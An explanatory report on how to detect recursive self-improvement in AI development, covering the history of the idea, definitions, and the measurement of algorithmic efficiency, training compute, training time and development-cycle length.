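# Indicators of recursive self-improvement in AI development, and whether they move together

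## What recursive self-improvement means and what would indicate it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which in turn contribute more. The idea goes back at least to the late 1950s, but it was speculation until recently because people did nearly all the work of building AI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

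The figure shows that AI takes part in AI development. But a count of code cannot show whether development is speeding up as a result, or whether it would keep speeding up if the company stopped hiring people and buying chips. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that larger jumps in capability from one model to the next would leave society no chance to learn from the faults of the systems in between. A leading company could also pull far ahead of a rival only a few months behind. Researchers therefore look for quantities that would indicate recursive self-improvement: the hardware a model needs, the time its development takes, the capability it adds, the share of the research that AI does, and how much one round of improvement strengthens the next. These quantities may not move together.

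### Origins of the idea

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in a 1959 report that a good enough machine could be used to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the best-known version of the argument, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and these could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

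Good's conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that a better designer will make enough extra progress to offset the growing difficulty of the next design. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called a version of this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The thesis may well be false. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of another input, such as chips or data.

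The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and its exact origin is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the non-profit Singularity Institute, with popularising and perhaps coining it. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used it to define a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and recursively improve itself. Yudkowsky had in mind a single self-modifying program and thought an "ultrarapid takeoff" to superintelligence was the most likely outcome.

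In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky tries to distinguish recursion from ordinary improvement with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. The friend's total now grows by $100,500 a year, which is still linear growth, although the friend argues that this is already recursion because past earnings have raised the rate of earning. The total would grow exponentially only if the friend kept reinvesting the payments. An AI tool that makes researchers somewhat faster is like the bond. It becomes part of a compounding process only if the extra research goes into a better tool and that tool speeds up research again.

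According to a later summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky expected a process that can improve other processes to either flatline or "FOOM" (run away) once someone turned it on itself, and thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. In 2026, AI companies instead describe people and AI systems working together on each new model, with gains arriving over months. Such gradual change is harder to interpret than a flat line or an explosion would be, so the choice of indicators matters.

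### What people mean by it in 2026

Almost everyone who uses the term "recursive self-improvement" agrees that it involves AI models' capabilities being used to improve AI models, but they disagree about how much of this feedback it takes. A note by two researchers at METR, a research organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, categorises current uses of the term. Some writers use it for any feedback at all. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for fully autonomous AI development.

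The *any feedback* sense of RSI is the easiest to satisfy. Ord deliberately adopts it, and includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fade. His early examples are a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods of optimising neural networks, and a 2022 project that used AI to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the basic operation in such networks. On this definition, RSI has been going on for a decade and can be detected without an indicator. Cunningham and colleagues add that almost any technology in human history could be described as contributing to its own improvement.

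*Full automation* is a much stricter test. Favaro and Clark use RSI to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and they wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". In the same month, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do from research that it does. They call AI research *automatable* once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. A company might still employ people after that point because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

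In their own analysis, they replace the term RSI with *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that AI systems are sufficient to keep AI progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. In their simplest model, this happens when a one percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than one percent. Their rough estimate for 2026 is that the feedback is below this threshold but has been getting stronger. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally.

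Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other, as two hypothetical companies show. At the first, AI takes over all research from the staff, at the same cost and quality. Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of the company's training methods takes twice as much research as the one before, but makes the AI only one and a half times as productive. Progress then slows even though research is fully automated. If one doubling takes six months, the next takes eight and the one after that nearly eleven.

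At the second company, people still choose every experiment, and AI does the rest. Each doubling again takes twice as much research as the last, but here each doubling also makes the whole team two and a half times as productive. The doublings take six months, then just under five, then just under four, even though the company hires nobody and buys no chips. Favaro and Clark similarly argue that acceleration could compound even if Claude never acquires good "research taste", the judgement about which problems are worth pursuing.

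The second company may not keep this up. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole. If choosing experiments initially takes a tenth of the total time, doing everything else instantly makes the process only ten times faster. A *growth spurt* is a temporary acceleration that ends when the part of the work that AI speeds up stops being the limit. While it lasts, it can look just like the start of a longer acceleration.

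### Compute, efficiency and capability

To train a large AI model, a company uses many chips to adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well on its training data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A company can supply the same training compute with a few chips over a long time or many chips over a short time. *Experimental compute* is the separate computation that goes into research runs that do not produce a released model, such as small-scale tests of a new method. The hardware cost of the final training run can therefore fall without a fall in the cost of the research behind it.

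*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its accuracy in predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. This example covers only one old model and one kind of accuracy, so efficiency may have grown at a different rate for larger models or for skills other than predicting text.

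*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses three times as many operations as before, with methods that are twice as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold. The concept is useful because either factor can substitute for the other. A company whose methods become twice as efficient can train the same model with half the operations, or a better model with the same number.

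Capability has no natural unit. It is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a score, but a benchmark can't distinguish good models from better ones once their scores approach the maximum. Favaro and Clark note that scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, which puts old and new models on the same scale.

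METR's *time horizon* measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a task takes a person. Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, could complete about half of software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of those that take a person about twelve hours, though the model may finish much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their own estimates, but they consider both measures flawed.

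### The expected pattern and its ordinary causes

If AI is improving AI, each new model should need less hardware than the one before, take less time to develop, and bring a larger gain in capability. The process should also be repeatable, with each model helping to build the next. The relevant unit of time is the *development cycle*, which runs from the start of research on one model generation to when developers use that generation to build the next. A training run is only one part of this cycle.

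The expectation also needs to specify that AI caused its own improvement, because a company could meet every other part of it through good management and a large budget. Each indicator has at least one such ordinary explanation.

| What an observer would see | How AI could cause it | An ordinary process with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| A given level of capability needs less hardware | AI finds more efficient training methods | Human researchers find them |
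| A development cycle takes less time | AI writes code and runs experiments faster than staff could | The company buys more chips and runs more experiments side by side |
| Each cycle adds more capability | AI contributes larger advances in method | The company spends more on each training run |
| AI does a larger share of the research | New models can do work that older ones could not | Staff make wider use of models they already have |
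| One cycle strengthens the next | The new model is a better researcher than the last | The new model sells better, and the revenue pays for more staff and chips |

These alternatives are plausible. Most of the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 came in years when AI wrote little of the code at AI companies, so human researchers can evidently produce a long, steep fall in hardware needs. Outside inputs have also grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company with inputs growing this fast should improve its models quickly even if its AI did no research.

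Revenue is the hardest of the ordinary causes to separate from recursive self-improvement, because it also forms a loop. Better models earn more money, which buys chips for making still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this "economic feedback loop" in their fuller model, where it can contribute to a self-sustaining acceleration, and they regard it as clearly under way inside AI companies. But the AI in this loop is a product that pays for research, as a successful drug pays for a drug company's laboratories. Both loops would show up as progress that feeds on itself, so an observer who wants to know whether AI is doing the research has to distinguish between them.

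The direct way to isolate the cause would be to run the same company twice, with the same staff and chips, once with AI assistance and once without. The ratio between the two outputs is the *uplift*. No company can do this for a whole generation of models. A partial substitute is to ask staff how much more they produce with AI than they would without it, though Favaro and Clark expect the true uplift at Anthropic to be somewhat lower than its staff reported. Another approach is to estimate how much progress the extra people and chips would have brought anyway and subtract it, but outsiders lack most of the figures they would need. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the largest gaps are the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies, the division of research spending between people, data and computation, and direct measures of the models' contribution, such as the share of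 technical advances that AI produced.

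## Hardware needed per model

"Hardware needed per model" can refer to several quantities. The narrowest is the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, which is the inverse of algorithmic efficiency. People also use the phrase for the training compute of a company's newest and best model, or for all the computation in a development cycle, including experiments. Researchers usually count operations instead of chips because chips get faster, so the same number of operations needs fewer chips over time even if training methods don't change.

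The compute needed to reach a fixed capability can fall while the compute used to train the newest model and the compute used in the whole development cycle both rise. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and uses nine times as many on experiments, so the whole cycle takes 10²⁶. Over the next year, its methods become three times as efficient, and it quadruples its compute for both purposes. Quadrupling would be ordinary growth, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The company could now match its old model with a third of the original operations, but its new model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations and the whole cycle takes 4 × 10²⁶.

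The company's hardware alone would not reveal better methods. Most of the research has concentrated on the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, because this measure comes closest to isolating improvements in methods.

### How researchers estimate efficiency

Companies rarely publish how efficient their methods are, so outside researchers estimate efficiency as the part of progress that growth in compute does not explain. For each model, they need an estimate of its training compute, a measure of its capability and its release date. If a model from 2025 matches one from 2023 with a ninth of the training compute, efficiency has risen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the growth that labour and capital do not explain. In both cases, the estimate also includes the effect of anything the researcher failed to count.

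Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) describes two ways of doing this with many models. The simpler one is to choose a narrow band of capability, plot the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure the slope. Few models fall within any one band, so one unusual pair can produce an implausible rate. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. That would be a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to about 240-million-fold in a year.

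The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models at once. This makes better use of scarce data, but the researcher has to assume how capability depends on compute and time. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and several co-authors assumed that methods improve exponentially and are equally good at every company on a given date. Ho now calls the assumption of equal quality clearly false. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation will give a wrong estimate of how much progress came from each. Parker Whitfill of METR argued that methods could be improving as much as nine times more slowly than the study estimated.

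### Estimates from threefold to tenfold a year

The 2024 study, still the usual reference point, found that efficiency grew about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. It covers only *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes *post-training*, the later stage, in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

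Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimated a sixfold yearly gain. Two other methods in the paper gave central estimates of tenfold and twentyfold, so the choice of method alone can change the estimate by a factor of three. In February 2026, Ho's best guess for all of training, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025.

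The gap between these rates compounds quickly. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If efficiency triples each year, training an equally capable model three years from now will take 10²⁶ divided by 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it will take 10²⁶ divided by 1,000, or 10²³. Many more organisations could afford 10²³ operations than 3.7 × 10²⁴.

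| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers | Compute for the same capability after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 comparison in Cunningham and colleagues | About 2.5-fold | One 2019 model's accuracy in predicting text, 2019–2026 | 6% of the original |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3.7% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | Benchmark scores, mostly reflecting pre-training | 0.5% |
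| Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's article (2026) | 10-fold | All training | 0.1% |
| MIRI (2025), low end | 16-fold | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 0.02% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how capability is measured. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an example in December 2026 of how much pre-training measures can miss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but differences in reinforcement learning led them to score 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An estimate based on text prediction would show almost no progress between them. Benchmarks, by contrast, can make efficiency appear to grow faster than it does, because developers can tune a model to do well on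 them in ways that don't carry over to real work.

The results also depend on which models are compared. Scher measured *catch-up* progress, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. A commenter on the forum version of Scher's post objected that some of the starting points, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama, had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The commenter expected Scher's method to give results similar to earlier work if those models were excluded. The high figures may well describe how fast a rival can catch up, but they are a poor guide to how fast the best methods are improving.

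The roughly 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is smaller than annual gains of threefold to tenfold would produce over seven years, which is between about 2,200-fold and ten-million-fold. One reason for the gap is that the GPT-2 comparison leaves out post-training. It also measures training time rather than the number of operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of competitions to train small language models as fast as possible, notes that engineers can cut training time without cutting operations. Some of the 700-fold gain may therefore come from keeping chips busier, so the gain in operations could be smaller.

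Outside estimates support the general claim that efficiency grows several-fold a year, but their ranges are much too wide to show whether that growth has recently sped up, which an observer looking for recursive self-improvement would need to know. If AI assistance doubled the growth of efficiency from fivefold to tenfold a year, both figures would fall well inside Ho's interval.

### Gains that depend on scale

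Most of these estimates assume that a better method reduces compute by the same factor whatever the model's size, so one that halves the compute for a small model also halves it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to account for the 2024 study's total gain between 2012 and 2023, about 22,000-fold, one innovation at a time.

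If an old method uses C operations and a new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute gain from the new method at that scale. One number describes the improvement at every scale only if f(C) is constant. If f(C) rises with C, a company with a larger training budget gains more from the new method.

The first experiments changed one component of a small language model at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers during training), and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Most changes reduced it by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold found by multiplying the individual gains, because the gains overlapped. These changes included the switch from the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, to the Transformer, which replaced it.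 Even with other papers' estimates for untested innovations, the total gain was under 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing progress by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The efficiency gap between them widened as compute grew, from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the switch to an early version of the Transformer. Another 3.7-fold comes from a change in how developers divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more data, and all other changes contribute 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two depend on the scale of training and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

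This indicator can show efficiency improving when nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models with increasing training compute that all use the same *mixture-of-experts* design, in which only part of the network is active for each piece of text. Efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. A chart that uses an old model as its baseline could therefore show exponential progress in methods when only training compute had grown.

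How much this distorts a company's own measurements depends on how old its baseline is. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra computation, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the efficiency gain is 2.5-fold.

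The corrected figure is lower but still substantial. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, which leaves little time for growing budgets to inflate the result. The correction would be far larger if the comparison went back to the LSTM. It would also matter more if AI improved the methods quickly while the supply of chips stayed nearly fixed, because gains that need larger budgets would then be hard to achieve.

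The Gundlach result has several limitations. The largest Transformers tested had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what leading models have, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the measured trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Dependence on scale also cannot explain progress when scale hardly changes. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

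If Ho is right, "algorithmic efficiency" is a slightly misleading name. Developers now filter their training data heavily, buy practice problems for reinforcement learning, and use existing models to write new training material. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similarly low estimate of the gain from improvements to the core learning algorithm, which is less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself. Better data still reduces the compute needed for a given capability, but that reduction may reflect a company's spending on data suppliers as much as the ingenuity of its human or AI researchers.

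### Distillation and computation at the time of use

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. Counting only the small model's training would show an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but it would leave out the compute used to train the large model, which the small one could not exist without.

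Distillation also does little to advance the frontier. If a company's largest model so far took 10²⁵ operations to train, distillation lets the company reproduce that model's abilities with fewer operations, but does not by itself let it build a better model with the same 10²⁵. It is a weak form of AI helping to build AI, and a fall in compute that comes from it is weak evidence about whether the next generation will be stronger. However, distillation probably does not fully explain the high estimates, since according to Epoch AI, some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

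A developer can also move computation from training to use. Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, get better results from a given amount of pre-training, but each answer takes considerably more computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A company that reaches the same score with a tenth of the training compute may therefore have saved hardware or only shifted the need for it from training to use, depending on how many questions the model answers. A company that runs thousands of copies of the model as research assistants would need the extra computation for every copy.

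### The newest models

The training compute of the newest models is simpler to define, but companies have mostly kept it secret. In a rare disclosure on 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, but also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

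When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that its training had taken around 10²⁷ operations, fewer than many outsiders had assumed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, noted that the long-run trend in training compute predicts roughly the same amount. Some of the year's leading Claude models used less than a tenth of the compute predicted by that trend.

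Greenblatt may still be right about Mythos, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov argued that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded 10²⁶. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the mid-sized Opus 4 series but lowered that estimate after the disclosure. The disclosed figure includes post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites, so it is not low because it omits reinforcement learning.

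Kaplan's statement is good evidence that a company can reach the frontier with much less training compute than outsiders thought necessary. It is weaker evidence of a trend, because an upper limit for one year cannot show how much compute changed from the year before. It also doesn't show who or what made the methods more efficient. The low figures may not last, since Nesov guesses that the training run Anthropic has delayed to January 2027 will produce a model larger than Fable and take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

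The disclosure also matters for the efficiency estimates, since Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. If outsiders think a new model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 10²⁶, they will underestimate its efficiency by a factor of four. An error by the same factor for every model would not change the estimated growth rate, but if outsiders have increasingly overestimated compute, efficiency has been growing faster than they calculated.

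Partial disclosure can leave the same ambiguity. In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Because the trend is measured against release date rather than training compute, either larger training runs or better methods could have produced the faster fall. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how much compute was used to train each model.

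### The whole development cycle

Even an exact figure for the newest model would cover only a small part of the hardware used to develop it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report the estimate as about 10% of the company's research compute for the final training runs of released models and 90% for experiments.

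With that split, even a large cut in compute for the final runs barely reduces the total. If OpenAI had halved the compute for its final runs and changed nothing else, its research compute would have fallen by 5%. If it had cut those runs to a tenth, the total would have fallen by 9%. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2026 studies that found similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, so the pattern does not seem limited to OpenAI. These ratios measure computation rather than money, and little can be learned from them about what the experiments were for. The 2024 estimate also predates most of the growth in the compute companies use to run AI research agents.

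Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year. Some of the companies' compute serves customers, so its growth is only a rough guide to the growth in research compute. But unless research's share has shrunk a great deal, both companies are using far more hardware for development each year, even as the compute needed to reach any given capability falls.

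If AI agents can design and run experiments, a company has reason to buy more chips for them. Rising experimental compute could therefore result from AI doing more research, or just from a larger budget, so an increase in total hardware is not evidence against recursive self-improvement.

The available figures are also per calendar year, while the indicator is per development cycle. Suppose a company's yearly research compute grows by half and its development cycle shortens from twelve months to six. Its compute per cycle then falls by a quarter, even though it is running more chips and its methods may not have improved.

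## Training time and the length of a development cycle

How long a training run takes depends on the training compute and on the hardware that performs it:

T = C / (N × S × U)

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, S is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. U is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

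Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on 25,000 chips. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that, so together they do 10¹⁹ operations per second and the run takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If the company buys another 75,000 chips, the same run takes 29 days. The methods are the same, and AI had nothing to do with the change. The real reduction in time would probably be smaller, because it is harder to keep 100,000 chips busy than 25,000. If each chip achieved 30% of its maximum speed instead of 40%, the run would take 39 days.

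AI can shorten a run by finding methods that reduce C or by raising U. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies have used models for years to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient. In the example, raising U from 40% to 50% would cut the original run from 116 days to 93. Buying 25% more chips would have the same effect, so an outsider who knew only the length of the run couldn't tell which change had shortened it.

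### How long frontier runs take

Training runs for leading language models have become longer. Epoch AI studied 38 models that were each among the five largest by training compute when published, and found that training time had grown about 40% a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

The table below shows how much the hardware matters in individual runs. The first four columns come from Epoch AI's data, and the last is compute divided by training time.

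| Model | Published | Training compute (operations) | Training time (days) | Average operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ |
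| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |

Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but took five days less to train, because xAI's hardware worked almost 18 times as fast. Falcon-180B used far less compute than either model and took twice as long. The largest runs seem to have stopped getting longer after GPT-4. If training time had kept growing 1.4-fold a year, a run in early 2025 would have taken about 180 days, twice as long as Grok 3's. But a few models are not enough to establish a new trend. The data also include no leading model after Grok 3, so they can't be used to tell whether runs became shorter once AI was writing most of the code.

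Kaplan said that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A run of that size would take less than about 26 days on the hardware that trained Grok 3. Anthropic may have used fewer or slower chips, but for a company with that much hardware, the length of the development cycle would depend more on the other stages than on the final training run.

There is also a limit to how long a run is worth continuing. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues point out in *The Longest Training Run* that a run that starts later can overtake a longer one by using better chips and methods. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and a company wants the best model it can get by a fixed date. A run of length L starts L years before that date, with chips and methods that are e^(−gL) times as good as those available on the date itself. Its effective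 compute is therefore proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that chip performance for a given price improves 1.35-fold. Combined, that is about a fourfold improvement a year, so g is about 1.4 and the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guessed, the limit falls to 4.6 months. Faster progress in methods therefore gives companies a reason to choose shorter runs even if they buy no chips, whether people or AI systems make that progress.

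### Releases and internal generations

A feedback loop depends on how soon a company's own researchers can use a better model to build the next one. The interval between generations used inside the company is a closer measure of this than training time or the interval between public releases.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains mathematically why this delay matters. In his model, a small extra gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity after a delay τ, while further progress becomes harder. R is the strength of this feedback relative to the rate at which progress becomes harder. If R is above one, the extra gain grows. When research is very fast relative to the delay, the gain grows at a rate of ln R / τ, so it multiplies by R once per delay. With R at 1.5, it grows 2.25-fold in a year if the delay is six months, and about fivefold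 if the delay is three months.

More research staff or chips can't raise growth above this rate unless they also shorten the delay or raise R. But shortening the delay does not raise R. If R is 0.8, an extra gain fades however short the cycle is, so a shorter cycle alone does not establish self-sustaining acceleration.

The delay between having an idea and using a model that incorporates it can be much longer than the interval between internal generations, because companies work on several generations at once. Suppose each generation takes nine months from the start of research to internal use, and the company starts a new one every three months. Its researchers get a better model every three months, but each idea still takes nine months to reach them in a model they can use for research. Starting projects more often could give them new models more often without shortening that delay. The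 company could shorten it by letting researchers use checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training.

Outsiders can usually see only public releases, and the trend depends on which ones they count. Anthropic released Claude 1 in March 2023, Claude 2 in July 2023, Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 in May 2025, at intervals of four, eight and fourteen months. Judging by whole version numbers, development was slowing. But after Claude 4, Anthropic released or announced a new model every two or three months: it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

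Other companies' releases are just as irregular. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, then GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro eight months later, on 18 November according to Epoch AI. Some of these releases were much larger advances than others. A developer can also produce several releases by giving the same pre-trained model more post-training, which takes less time than pre-training a new one.

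Even a consistent count of releases would miss the models that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release. Anthropic's chart of the code its staff produce marks the start of internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. The time between the two can vary with safety tests, competition, and the number of chips available to serve customers. If a company's researchers get new models in January, April and July, but it releases only the first, in March, and the third, in September, the public sees a six-month interval instead of the internal three-month one.

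The two intervals can move in opposite directions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Amodei described safety measures that included a pause in Anthropic's model launches. If internal development continues during such a pause, the release interval grows while researchers keep getting better models. Releases are therefore a reasonable record of what customers can use, but weak evidence of how fast the loop runs.

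### A partly accelerated cycle

AI speeds up some parts of a development cycle more than others. Suppose a cycle takes 20 weeks. Research work, such as designing methods, writing code and analysing small experiments, takes 12 weeks, and the final training run and testing take the other eight. If AI makes the research work four times as fast, that work takes three weeks. If the final run and testing still take eight, the whole cycle takes 11 weeks and is about 1.8 times as fast.

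This is Amdahl's law again. If a fraction p of the cycle becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.6 and s is 4. Even if the research took no time, the cycle would take eight weeks, a speedup of only 2.5-fold. If the next model makes research another four times as fast, the cycle shortens from 11 weeks to 8.75, a further speedup of less than 1.3-fold. A third fourfold gain saves only about half a week. AI has improved by the same factor each time, but the cycle length alone would suggest that the acceleration is nearly over.

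The company could shorten the cycle further by speeding up the other steps. If the final run takes six of the remaining eight weeks and the company doubles its chips, the 11-week cycle falls to eight weeks. Without AI, the same purchase would have cut a 20-week cycle to 17. Chips save three weeks in both cases, but those weeks are a larger share of the shorter cycle. A company with strong AI assistance therefore has more reason to buy chips, which makes it harder to tell whether AI or chips shortened its cycle. The company could also keep the 20-week cycle and use the saved time to develop a better model.

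Beyond a certain point, extra chips shorten the final run less and less, because each update to the model depends on the updates before it. Companies also tend to use their hardware for larger runs instead of faster ones. If the six-week run in the example became 1.4 times as long, in line with the trend since 2020, it would add 2.4 weeks to the cycle and cancel more than a quarter of the nine weeks AI had saved.

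New hardware can take even longer to arrive. Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in compute considerably lengthens the time from starting a project to deploying the product. AI might help plan a data centre, but builders still have to construct it and connect it to power. These delays limit how often a company can make large increases in training compute, though they don't affect a company that already has enough chips.

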